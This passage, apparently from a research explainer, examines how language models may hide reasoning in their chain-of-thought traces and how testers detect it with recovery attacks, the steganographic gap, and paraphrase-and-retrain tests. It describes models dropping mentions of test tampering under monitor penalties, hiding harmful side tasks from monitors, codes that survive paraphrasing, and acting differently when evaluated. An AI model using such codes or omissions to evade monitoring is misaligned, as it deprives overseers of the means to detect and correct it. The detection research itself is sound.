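A reader who has only the trace can tell that the coin ended on the side it started on, but not which side that was. A reader who also has the prompt knows that the coin started on heads, so "R" must mean heads, "L" must mean tails, and the coin ended on heads. The reader can check this decoding against the three flips, since random letters would fit all three only one time in eight.

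With fair random flips, a reader who has only the starting side or only the trace has a 50% chance of naming the final side, but a reader who has both can name it with certainty. A tester who showed the attacker only the trace would therefore conclude that the code was safe. A reader with the complete prompt, including the flips, could work out the final side without the trace. The trace would not improve that reader's baseline guess, and decoding it would show only how the model writes.

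The code becomes a serious leak when the model reuses it, because someone who has decoded one trace can read thousands of others from the same model without seeing their prompts. The final answers also help with decoding, since the filter doesn't apply to them. If a trace ends with "L" and the answer below it is "tails", the reader can infer that "L" means tails without seeing the prompt.

A code for people's names has more possible keys, since five names can be matched to five pseudonyms in 120 ways. But a reader who has the story rarely needs to try them. In one of Skaf's traces, "p" enters a meeting room and moves a silver letter opener, so the reader can identify "p" by checking who does that in the story.

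Some substitutes are poor pseudonyms because they don't distinguish the people they replace. The same trace uses "j" for both Julia and Joshua, so the letter alone doesn't show which one is meant. This protects the characters better but makes the trace less useful to a model that has to keep them apart. A model that relies on its written notes needs distinct symbols for the things it must distinguish, and the pattern of those symbols helps an outsider decode them.

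A pseudonym can reveal more than a deletion. If the clinic's model learns to write "condition K" instead of "HIV", a reader can collect every sentence about K from a thousand traces. The reader might learn from one sentence that K rules out simvastatin, and from another that treatment keeps K undetectable in the blood. Each sentence alone could fit several diseases, but the reader knows from the shared label that they are all about the same one.

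Intentions are harder to decode this way because the prompt rarely states them. If a coding agent has learned to write "tidy the output" when it means to tamper with the tests, nothing in the task description explains the phrase. A monitor would need runs where the project's change history shows that the agent tampered with the tests, and could then look for phrases that are common in those runs and rare in others.

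### How readable the substitutes are

Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic if a given monitor fails to detect it and the model relies on it. By that definition, the word "times" is steganographic to a filter that searches only for an asterisk. Schulz and colleagues object that the reasoning in these experiments "stays legible" and isn't hidden in innocent-looking text. Their description of the traces is correct. Any capable reader understands "times" and can work out "R" and "L" in a coin problem with a moment's thought, and none of the three tasks produced text that passed for reasoning about something else.

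Substitute words that readers can understand make a privacy officer's job harder, because the filter would find no forbidden words while an ordinary reader could still recover the content. A low count of forbidden words is therefore poor evidence that training has sanitized a trace, so the developer has to test whether a reader can recover the content.

For a safety monitor, the objection is reassuring only if a word filter applies the penalty during training. A language model that penalized any mention of the coin's state would catch "times" and probably "R", so only a less obvious code would escape the penalty. The coin-flip model found a simple code in only one of three runs, so it would probably take longer to find a less obvious one.

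Schulz and colleagues tested a harder form of concealment. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to solve five-step coin-type problems while hiding the intermediate results in the formatting of ordinary-looking answers to other questions. They used the model's answers rather than its traces, and switched its normal reasoning off. They also supplied the code, so the model didn't have to invent one. After 760 training steps, it got only 69% of the intermediate results right, compared with 50% for guessing. By contrast, it learned to reason in an openly unreadable code almost immediately.

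When the visible task was instead a packing puzzle, the model could hide the results in its choice of which combinations of items to try, and accuracy reached 100% within about twenty steps. The stories in Holtzman and West's experiments also revealed more than the rigid five-paragraph essays. In both cases, text that leaves the writer many arbitrary choices has more room for hidden content. Developers who want traces that are hard to hide content in should probably worry more about long exploratory reasoning than about short derivations.

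### When penalized intentions disappear

The words in Skaf's coin task carried information that the model used, but an announcement such as "Let's hack" may not. The second case arises in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), an OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues in which penalized thoughts about cheating disappeared from the traces while the cheating continued.

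Skaf and colleagues and Schulz and colleagues both point out that nobody had shown the model to be using hidden content in those traces, so the plan may not have been disguised in the text. Suppose a coding agent can pass its tests by making the program exit before they run. This takes one line of code, and writing "Let's hack" first doesn't make that line any easier to produce. If a penalty removes the remark, the agent needs nothing to replace it. Alternatively, the agent may have needed to plan and now does so inside the network.

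If a reader could predict cheating better from the penalized traces than from the prompts alone, the traces would be leaking information about the cheating. To show that the model used the hidden plan, a tester would also have to alter the suspected words and see whether the cheating changed, as Skaf and colleagues did with the letters.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to pass the visible tests on short programming problems while evading a monitor that read its traces. The model's programs often failed hidden tests. A separate monitor that saw only the traces flagged 1.4% of the programs that failed and 2.9% of the others, so its warnings did not help identify the bad programs.

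The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding a trace if it made the program that followed it more likely than other traces for the same problem did. The monitor now caught 37.4% of the bad programs and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the others. Length doesn't explain the improvement. A model rewarded only for writing more produced traces of almost the same length, but with those traces the monitor caught only 3.9% of the bad programs.

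This method could itself encourage a private code, since a meaningless word that always precedes a particular program also makes that program more likely. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing which programs followed from a given trace. Without this penalty, the monitor caught more bad programs (54.5%) but also falsely flagged 20.1% of the others.

The improvement doesn't prove that the earlier traces contained the missing content. Further training may have led the model to describe what it was already doing, which the paper calls revelation, or to behave differently and describe that, which it calls replacement. Some replacement seems likely, because the restricted method also produced the highest share of programs that passed the hidden tests (48.6%). Finding out what the earlier traces revealed requires attacking those traces.

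### Training that scores only the output

OpenAI says it has a policy against grading traces directly during reinforcement learning because of results like Baker's. But Drori and colleagues reported in 2025 that supervising only the output can change the trace too.

One reason is that the same network writes both the trace and the answer. Korbak and colleagues had warned that training the output to look good could affect the trace through these shared weights. If a clinic model loses reward for naming diagnoses in its answers, it may learn to avoid naming them in its trace too.

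The other reason is that the output depends on the trace. A model that has written "HIV" three times in its reasoning is more likely to repeat it in the answer and lose reward. Traces that never mention the diagnosis more often lead to answers that omit it, so training reinforces those traces even though nobody scores them directly.

Korbak and colleagues describe two less direct kinds of pressure. If people see the traces when they rate answers, their opinion of the reasoning can affect the ratings used in later training. Developers also use monitors to find training tasks that reward cheating, and then repair them. Over many training runs, the cheating that remains may be the kind that doesn't show up in traces.

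Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that the indirect effect is large. Its author guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that a major cause is training on outputs, because the models don't sharply separate thinking from answering. The author also expects such pressure to change mainly a model's habit of writing things down, not its need to do so. If this is right, the missing content will mostly be remarks the model didn't need, and the trace will often contain no coded version of them to decipher.

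### Traces exposed to reward by accident

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had let traces influence reward by mistake. Anthropic reported in its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed traces to the code that assigns reward in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected their ability to keep secrets.

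According to Redwood Research, Anthropic had made this kind of error before, exposing fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Traces from Claude Opus 4 had also been open to scoring, apparently because the company hadn't clearly decided whether to prevent it.

In May, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded the reasoning traces of several released models, including GPT‑5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT‑5.1 to GPT‑5.4. An automated system found the problem. OpenAI saw no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

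Redwood Research reviewed this evidence and mostly agreed. OpenAI had shown that letting the grading models see the traces made no easily measurable difference to the scores they gave, and that its general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. It had also run experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces, and found no large changes in the properties it measured. Nearly all of these experiments affected more samples than the accidents had. The reviewer said this removed 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused.

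The accident could still have suppressed rare remarks. The affected grader handled 1.5% of the training runs for GPT‑5.4 Thinking. In a hypothetical from Redwood Research, the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those runs, or 15 in every million training runs, and lost reward each time. Training could then teach the model to stop mentioning it while barely changing its average monitorability score. Redwood Research puts the chance that the accident suppressed concerning remarks of this sort at about 3%.

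It would be hard to settle the matter with a recovery test, because a tester who doesn't know what the model stopped mentioning doesn't know what to ask the attacker to recover. Comparing the model with a version from before the faulty training could help, but only if the tester sampled enough runs to find a remark that appears in one run in a thousand.

Catching the error before training is much easier. Redwood Research suggests that someone inspect 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01% do, the inspection will miss them 99% of the time. For such rare errors, it proposes an automatic check that changes only the trace in an episode and tests whether the reward changes.

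## Comparing readers to find information only the model can use

Suppose the clinic's model has learned to write "her immune condition" instead of "HIV". An outsider who recovers the diagnosis from the trace shows that the readable text still reveals it. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the trace might contain no information about the diagnosis or might encode it in a way the outsider can't read.

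A test for encoded reasoning needs two readers to tell these two cases apart. The tester gives the trace to the model that wrote it and to an outside reader of similar ability, and asks both the same question. If the trace helps the model much more than the outside reader, it probably contains something the outside reader can't read. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a measure called the steganographic gap.

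The older way to detect hidden messages is to compare a suspicious text with texts known to contain none. Nobody has a collection of reasoning traces known to be free of hidden messages, and building one would require already knowing which traces contain them. Strange wording isn't a reliable sign either, because odd phrases can be a harmless by-product of training and a good code looks like ordinary text.

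### Usable information

Encrypting a letter leaves all its information in place, but a reader without the key can't use it. Classical information theory assumes an ideal reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead measured how much a text helps a limited class of readers to predict something. In the more general form that Anwar and colleagues use, the formula is

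I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X)

- Y is the correct answer to the tester's question, for instance whether the patient has HIV.
- X is everything the reader sees apart from the trace, such as the question and a redacted prompt.
- Z is the trace.
- V is the class of readers, for instance one language model under every prompt the tester might give it.
- U_V(Y | X) is the best average score that any reader in V can reach without the trace, and U_V(Y | X, Z) is the best average score with it.
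- I_V(Z → Y | X) is the usable information in the trace about the answer, for that class of readers.

If the best reader in the class is right 60% of the time without the trace and 85% with it, the usable information is 25 percentage points. The baseline guess requires the same subtraction. *Conditional probing* (2021) used it to measure what a representation of a text adds to a baseline.

Xu and colleagues scored readers by the probability they gave to the correct answer. Anwar and colleagues allowed any score but mostly used accuracy, because probabilities from different language models are hard to compare.

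The class of readers must include some that can ignore the trace, so usable information is never negative. Real models sometimes do worse with a confusing trace than without one. In that case, Anwar and colleagues use the score without the trace for both terms, which makes the usable information zero.

### From two readers to one number

The steganographic gap, Δ, is the usable information for the trace's own model minus the usable information for the outside reader:

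Δ = I_own − I_out

Dividing by the own model's gain gives the normalized gap:

Δ / I_own = 1 − I_out / I_own

When both gains are positive and the own model's is the larger, this is the share of the trace's usable information that the outside reader can't get. A value of 0 means that both readers gain equally, and 1 means that the outsider gains nothing. (Anwar and colleagues call the own model the Receiver and the outside reader the Sentinel.)

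To measure the gap, a tester goes through these steps:

1. Choose a question with a known answer, and a way to score it. The question can differ from the task the model was working on. A coding agent's trace comes from fixing a bug, but the question might be whether the agent knew how to get around the tests.
2. Collect traces. Anwar and colleagues usually took five traces for each task, and ten answers from each reader for each trace, to reduce the effect of chance.
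3. Ask both readers the question without the trace, then again with it. The prompts tell them to answer immediately, and in most of the experiments an answer could be no longer than ten tokens. This leaves little room to work out the answer in writing.
4. Subtract each reader's score without the trace from its score with it, and compare the two gains.

Suppose the clinic redacts the diagnosis from its prompts, and both readers guess it correctly 60% of the time without the trace. With the trace, the clinic's own model gets 90% and the outsider gets 63%. The gains are 30 and 3 points, so the gap is 27 points and the normalized gap is 0.9, which suggests that the trace encodes the diagnosis in a form the outsider mostly can't read. If both readers had reached 90%, the gap would be zero, but the trace would still have a serious leak in readable text.

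The gap measures what a model can get from a trace when a tester tells it to use the trace. It doesn't show that the model relied on the same words when it first did the task. To show that, the tester has to alter the words, as Skaf and colleagues did.

### Coin flips with two codebooks

To check the measure on known codes, Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on Skaf's coin-flip task. The first used no code. The second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third wrote "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Both readers had to identify which side the coin ended on.

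| Model that wrote the trace | Outside reader | Own model's gain | Outside reader's gain | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four code words | Knows two of them | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Four code words | Knows none | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Two code words | Knows none | 0.50 | about 0.15 | 0.70 |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the other two in the row.)

Guessing is right about half the time, so the model's own gain of 0.52 from the trace is close to the maximum. The reader that knew only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 0.37, a gap of 0.15, so it missed 29% of the model's gain (0.15/0.52). The reader with no codebook missed 92%. When the outside reader was an identical copy of the model, the gap was close to zero, as it should be.

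The number of unknown words doesn't determine the gap, since the outside reader lacks two code words in both the first and last rows, but the gaps are 0.29 and 0.70. A reader with part of the codebook can probably use the familiar words to work out some of the others. If half the traces ended in a familiar word and the reader could use only those, it would gain about 0.25, but it gained 0.37.

The low scores of the reader with no codebook are more surprising, because it also saw the coin problem, and the coin's starting side reveals what the first code word means. For the two-word traces, the published prompt template also includes a note that "Sun" and "Moon" are code words. The reader was a small model that had to answer immediately, so it probably had no chance to work out the code and apply it.

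### More time for the outside reader

Anwar and colleagues tested this by making outside readers think for longer. Whenever a reader was about to stop before using a set number of tokens, they added the word "Wait". On the two-word traces, the gap shrank as this number grew, for readers with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. The readers also wrote more often that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails, so at least part of the improvement came from decoding the trace.

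Thinking longer about a trace doesn't add information to it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing a text can't create information but can make the existing information easier to use. Its example is that a model learns more easily from embeddings than from short word sequences.

Longer thinking creates a new problem for the test, because a reader with enough time can solve the coin problem without the trace. Anwar and colleagues told their readers never to solve it themselves. A tester could also give the reader the same thinking time when measuring its score without the trace. Subtracting that score would then remove the effect of whatever the reader can work out for itself.

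The gap therefore depends on both the trace and the reader. A monitor that can't break a code when limited to ten tokens may break it with a thousand, so the tester should give the outside reader as much time as the real monitor will have.

### A paraphraser that learned the code

Rewriting a trace could close the gap either by helping the outsider or by destroying information the model needs. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser on the four-word traces, rewarding it when the rewritten trace reduced the gap. To rule out the second outcome, they penalized it when the model answered correctly with the original trace but not with the rewritten one. They trained a comparison paraphraser with only the penalty.

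| Trace | Own model's gain | Gain of the reader with no codebook | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Comparison paraphraser | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Paraphraser trained to reduce the gap | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

The comparison paraphraser mostly copied the code words. When the other paraphraser replaced them with "Heads" and "Tails", the outside reader gained almost as much as the model. This shows that the outside reader was capable enough and had only lacked the meanings of the code words.

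The training reward depended on whether the readers' answers were correct, so the paraphraser had thousands of chances to learn what the words meant. A developer who didn't know the correct answers couldn't train it this way. If the code concealed a patient's diagnosis, the paraphraser would also undo the sanitization.

### The same trace under two questions

The gap also depends on what the tester asks. Anwar and colleagues showed this with Rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and leaves digits unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote traces for school maths problems. The model then saw the original trace, while a copy of it, acting as the outside reader, saw a version with some words in Rot13. This simulates a code that the model understands perfectly but the outside reader has to decipher unaided.

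In one version of the test, the model first spelled out every number in words so that the cipher would affect the numbers too. Without a trace, both readers got 32% of the answers right. With half the words in cipher, the outside reader got 67% and the model itself got 91%, a normalized gap of 0.41. With all the words in cipher, the outside reader did worse than it had without a trace, and the normalized gap reached 1.

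In another version, they left the digits in place. They also added a sentence to about half of the traces in which the model remarks that it is being tested, and asked the readers whether the trace contained such a remark. These are the results with 80% of the words in cipher:

| Question | Either reader without the trace | Own model with the trace | Outside reader with the trace | Normalized gap |
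|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the answer to the problem? | 32% | 91% | 91% | 0 |
| Does the trace mention a test? | 50% | 95% | 51% | 0.97 |

The outsider could use the numbers to find the answer, but not to notice the remark. A monitor who asked only about the maths would have concluded that nothing was hidden in the trace, even though most of its words were unreadable.

The tester has to ask about the omitted content itself. In the clinic example, the obvious question of which drug the model will recommend could easily show no gap between readers, since the trace may name the drug openly while conveying the diagnosis in code.

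Anwar and colleagues also trained a model to write its traces in a cipher. The gap mostly widened with more training, partly because some outside readers returned empty answers.

### Loan summaries with a tone

The codes described so far were all private. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a task in which a model can get around a ban without a private code. The model reviews loan applications, and the applicant's nationality affects how well the loan performs. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the model's notes. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to pass on the nationality in a disguised form.

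In the version that Anwar and colleagues built, a model with 7 billion parameters first writes a summary of the application and then decides from the summary alone. The correct answer in the training data is to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. Judging by whether income exceeds expenses matches these answers only 70% of the time. The model didn't discover a code by itself, so the researchers first rewarded it when, without mentioning nationality, it wrote favourably about Welsh applicants and unfavourably about English ones. After further training on the decisions, it was right about 90% of the time.

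They then compared the trained model with the original model. They removed the nationality from the application and asked each reader two questions about the summary.

On the loan decision, both readers reached about 88%, and the outsider gained slightly more from the summary than the trained model did, so the gap was slightly negative. The summary's tone conveyed information that the rules were meant to keep out, and any capable model can tell a favourable summary from an unfavourable one. Anwar and colleagues call this a public encoding scheme, which by their definition isn't steganographic. It still conveyed the information despite a ban on mentioning nationality, so a gap of zero doesn't show that sanitization worked.

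Neither reader gained anything on nationality. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the summary doesn't encode nationality in a form that either model can decode, but the information must be there, because nationality completely determines the decision in these data. A reader that predicts the decision correctly 88% of the time needs only one extra step to name the nationality equally often, which is to answer "Welsh" whenever it expects an acceptance.

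Neither reader took that step, probably because neither knew the rule. The original model had no reason to associate a favourable summary with Wales. The trained model had learned to choose a tone based on nationality and make a decision based on tone, but it had never practised inferring nationality from tone. Someone who learns vocabulary only from English to French can have similar trouble translating from French to English.

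The formula uses the best reader in the class, and a 7-billion-parameter model could surely associate praise with Welsh applicants. The measured zero is therefore too low, because the prompts the researchers tried didn't produce such a reader. An attacker who knew about the lender's bias, or had a few dozen summaries with known nationalities, could probably recover the nationality of most applicants.

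A model may also start with a public code and switch to a private one later. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in Farquhar's original experiment also started with tone, then after much more training moved to a private code that did produce a positive gap. Their own training became unstable before reaching that point. A developer who measures the gap only once, early in training, could miss such a change.

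### A fair outside reader

A positive gap indicates a code only if the outside reader is otherwise as capable as the model. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a small example. Suppose the answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the "trace" is that number with random noise added. A reader that answers 1 whenever the trace is above one half is right 69% of the time, while a reader that always answers 1 is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 points even though the trace contains no code.

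Unfamiliar style can have the same effect. In another loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write its headings in capitals for English applicants and in lowercase for Welsh ones. The outside reader, which was trained on ordinary summaries, was right on 68% of those but only 48% of the coded ones. The model that knew the code scored 100%. The coded summaries were longer and more hesitantly worded than the ordinary ones, and the outside reader tended to approve everyone. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, it scored 65%, so about 17 of the 52 points in the original gap came from the style rather than the code.

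A model might have an advantage in reading any text it wrote itself, even without a code. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*. The models they tested were poor at noticing edits to a trace, and about equally poor whether the trace was their own or another model's. This is weak evidence, because noticing an edit is different from extracting an answer, but it suggests that a similar model without the code is a reasonable comparison.

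The model from before the training in question is often the best outside reader, since it has similar abilities and hasn't learned the code. However, it may share associations that a human monitor lacks, which would make the gap too small. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several outside readers of different strengths. If the gap persists with the strongest of them, a difference in ability is less likely to explain it. If human monitors will read the traces, the comparison should include people or models that approximate human understanding.

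The model that produced the trace can also distort the comparison. If it detects the test, it could deliberately do worse with its own trace than it is able to, which would hide the gap between its score and the outside reader's. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is hard to do well, because a model that seemed to gain nothing from its own reasoning would look suspicious. It would have to match the outside reader's score without being told which reader was used.

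### Effects that the test can't see

The comparison also assumes that hidden content changes an answer during the test. If a coding agent leaves itself an encoded reminder to do something next month, the reminder won't help either reader answer the test question.

The comparison can also miss content that is useful only when combined with a fact the tester left out. Suppose the agent tampers with the tests in half of its runs, and its trace contains a coded word meaning either "same" or "opposite". "Same" tells the agent to tamper if the run is real and behave if it is an evaluation, and "opposite" tells it to do the reverse. If real runs and evaluations are equally common and unrelated to the word's meaning, neither the agent nor the outsider can predict tampering from the word alone. Once the tester adds whether the run is real, the agent can predict the tampering perfectly and the outsider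 still can't. Anwar and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general, and mention a model's awareness of being evaluated as one fact that could matter here.

They also prove that no finite list of questions is enough. For any list, someone could construct a hidden message that is unrelated to the answer to each listed question but reveals the answer to another question. A provider's watermark is a harmless example, since it may identify the model that produced the text but won't help either reader with a coin flip or a diagnosis.

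A hidden message that helps the model cheat must contain information about the cheating, so a tester can detect it by asking about the cheating. Each additional question also rules out more possible messages. The method works best when the tester already knows which problems to look for.

### Negative gaps and small gains

A negative gap means that the trace helped the outside reader more than it helped its own model. This often happens when the outside reader is weaker. On the maths problems, the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 32% to 91% with its own unencrypted traces, a gain of 59 points. A 3-billion-parameter reader rose from 15% to 93% with the same traces, a gain of 78 points. The gap was −19 points because the smaller reader had more room to improve.

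Such a reader can hide a real code. With a quarter of the words in cipher, the gap with the small reader was still −2.5 points, while the gap with an outside reader of equal strength was 5 points. A tester should look at all four scores before treating a gap near zero as evidence that there is no code.

The normalized gap is also unreliable when the model itself gains little, because the formula then divides by a small number. In the coin-flip test, the gains were 52 and 37 points, so an error of one point in each would still leave the normalized gap between 0.25 and 0.32. If the gains were 2 points and 1 point, the same errors could put it anywhere from −1 to 1. Anwar and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks on which written reasoning helps a lot.

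Small gains may become more common as models do more of their reasoning internally, and they are also hard to measure. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, point out that a model asked for a direct answer may write out its reasoning anyway, which inflates its score without reasoning. They compared simply asking for a direct answer with beginning the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words. For the most accurate of their 36 models, the measured gain from reasoning was 2.7 points with the first method and 16.0 with the second.

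If an outside reader gained 2 points from that model's traces, the normalized gap would be 0.26 with the smaller figure and 0.88 with the larger one. The ten-token limit in Anwar's main experiments should prevent most of this problem, but Ariel and colleagues note that users can no longer turn off reasoning in flagship models. For those models, a tester can report the two gains in percentage points with their margins of error, and omit the ratio unless the model's own gain is clearly above zero.

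## Paraphrasing traces and retraining models on them

Two tests, unlike recovery attacks and the steganographic gap, don't require the tester to ask about specific content. The tester can reword a trace and check whether the model does worse with the new wording, which would suggest that the original words carried more than their ordinary meaning. The tester can also train a second model on the traces and check what it learns.

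### Rewording a trace

Suppose the clinic's model uses "overall" as its code for patients with HIV and "in general" for everyone else. Before it picks the drug, a second model paraphrases the trace and uses the two phrases interchangeably. The trace no longer shows which patients have HIV, so unless the clinic's model goes back to the prompt, it will recommend simvastatin to some of them. If the choice of phrase had only been a habit of style, the paraphrase would not have changed the recommendations.

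Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, tested paraphrasing as a defence against such codes. They thought the models of the time probably didn't use any, because earlier work had shown that exact phrasing made little difference to the models' answers on maths and logic problems, so they trained a model to use one.

GPT‑3.5 Turbo had to give political opinions that matched the user's. Each user's biography gave a birth year, an age, and whether the user had liked the president elected when they were that age. To infer the user's politics, the model had to work out the election year and recall who won. Roger and Greenblatt assigned a different bland opening sentence to each of the 18 possible elections, and trained the model on 2,000 examples to begin its answer with the sentence for the election in the user's biography.

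With this code, the model matched the user's politics 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. A model trained to begin with one of the same sentences, chosen at random, did no better than when answering directly, so the extra words alone didn't help. In two of the six training runs, the model didn't learn to use the code accurately. If those two runs scored 54%, the other four averaged 93%.

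Roger and Greenblatt then measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They had models hide random messages in their answers, for example by opening with one of 16 phrases, stating an age or inventing an acronym. GPT‑3.5 Turbo paraphrased the answers, and a decoder tried to read the messages. Almost always, fewer than 2 bits per answer survived, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Paraphrasing barely affected the quality of maths solutions but lowered the quality of answers to open-ended requests by 8%.

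They concluded that this would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. This is less reassuring for privacy, because a single bit can reveal whether a patient has HIV. The average can also hide occasional large leaks. Under their formula, a 30-bit message that gets through intact one time in 12 counts as about 2 bits.

A paraphraser can't safely change everything. The order of two function calls may carry a message, but the paraphraser may be unable to determine whether swapping them would break the program. If a trace contains a large prime number for a cryptographic program, the paraphraser may be unable to produce another one. A stronger model would help with both problems, but it might also be able to read hidden messages and preserve them. Roger and Greenblatt therefore recommend a paraphraser too weak to read them.

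### Training one copy on each version

A model may do worse with a paraphrased trace because the style is unfamiliar. Roger later explored paraphrasing Claude's reasoning while the model was still working on a problem. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks, with no rewording, cut its accuracy on maths problems by 7%. A tester who hadn't checked this could have mistaken the drop for evidence that the trace contained a code.

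In 2025, at Anthropic, Roger avoided this problem by training a model to write in the paraphrased style itself. The test has four steps:

1. Collect traces that led to correct answers. Roger used 10,000 traces on maths problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have another model paraphrase them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this, with some randomness in its choice of words and with rules that standardized the formatting.
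3. Take the base model, meaning the network before the training that made it a reasoning assistant. Train one copy on the original traces and another on the paraphrases.
4. Give both copies new problems, let each write its own traces, and compare their accuracy.

If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached its answers partly through coded wording, the copy trained on the original traces could learn the code. The copy trained on the paraphrases should do worse, because the paraphraser would have removed most of the code.

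The two copies scored almost the same on 1,500 samples. Roger also trained one copy to answer with an empty trace and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, and reasoning in writing raised the score by more than 50 percentage points. Without these controls, the similar scores would show little, because a model that can answer without its trace will do equally well with any wording.

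Roger also estimated how much encoded reasoning the result could have missed. After reading the paraphrases, Roger assumed that they had broken at least a fifth of any link between the wording and the later reasoning. Encoded reasoning could then account for at most five times the observed difference, or about 7 points. This implies an observed difference of about 1.4 points, which could be chance because each score had a standard error of about one point. On the same assumption, a difference of 5 points would allow for 25 points of encoded reasoning, or half of a 50-point benefit, which Roger would have found very concerning.

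This limit is rough because it depends on a judgment about how thorough the paraphrasing was and on the assumption that the benefits of reasoning are additive. A little readable reasoning might produce most of the 50 points by itself, in which case there could be more hidden reasoning than the limit allows.

Variations on the experiment mostly agreed with the main result. Smaller base models scored much lower, but did about equally well with either version of the traces. The student did slightly worse when the paraphraser worked on one chunk of a trace at a time, but Roger hadn't filtered those paraphrases for large changes in length, so the comparison wasn't exact.

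Deleting words at random was less informative, because it would break a fragile code but also make the text harder for a base model to learn from. Removing 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and removing 20% lowered it much more, for both original and paraphrased traces.

### Results in system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card describing each major model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on ruling out encoded content in the model's reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again found that training on paraphrased traces didn't reduce performance, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

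In April 2026, Anthropic reported the same test on Claude Mythos Preview, using 9,000 maths traces and Claude Sonnet 4 as the paraphraser. The two copies performed very similarly. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the card, reports about 86.4% accuracy for both. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses from its traces on maths tasks.

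The traces came from an earlier version of the model, because repeating the test on the final one would have taken too many resources. Most of the reinforcement learning was complete by then, and Anthropic expects that any encoded reasoning would emerge gradually.

A bigger limitation is that all 9,000 traces came from maths problems the model solved without tools. The training error that exposed this model's traces to the reward code mostly affected computer use and office work. If the error taught the model to encode anything, it probably did so on tasks the test left out.

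Even a perfect result wouldn't show that a trace is complete, as Anthropic acknowledges. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 4% to 5% of attempts, compared with 0% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did better when it had more time to reason because it kept the side task out of its trace. Paraphrasing can't remove information about the side task from a trace that contains none.

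Newer models are better at this kind of omission than the ones OpenAI tested in March. In Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that Mythos 5 obeyed restrictions on its trace 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. The institute also found that Mythos 5 could often complete harmful side tasks without writing any reasoning.

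Anthropic also describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser, heavier in jargon and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, so a weaker paraphraser might damage these traces by accident. The June card's contents list has no section on encoded content, and neither does the one in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, although both cards cover the model's ability to control its traces. Anthropic may have run the test without giving it a section, but the April result can't be assumed to hold for the newer models.

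### Codes that the test would miss

A paraphraser that changes words consistently can preserve a code. If it always turns "overall" into "on the whole" and leaves "in general" alone, the wording still divides the clinic's patients into the same two groups, and the student can learn the new phrase as easily as the old one. Roger's paraphraser chose its words partly at random to make this less likely. A paraphraser may also copy code words because they look like ordinary content. Anwar's comparison paraphraser mostly did this with the four code words.

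Codes based on meaning are harder to remove. For example, the clinic's model might discuss exercise before diet for patients with HIV, and diet before exercise for everyone else. A good paraphrase would usually keep that order. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) found that codes of this general type survive ordinary paraphrasing better than codes based on keywords.

The student might also fail to learn the code from the original traces. Both copies would then perform equally well, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the traces contained no code. In Roger and Greenblatt's experiment, a third of the training runs failed to teach a code with only 18 sentences, even though the researchers had designed the examples to teach it.

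The tester can check whether the student learned everything that mattered in the original traces by comparing it with the model that wrote them. If the student does much worse, it may have missed something. Roger found only a small difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes incomplete learning an unlikely explanation in that case.

A code might also have helped the original model during training without being necessary afterwards. The model might have used coded notes to discover a good method, which the student can learn from the readable steps. Equal scores would show that the student can manage without the code, but not that the original model never used it.

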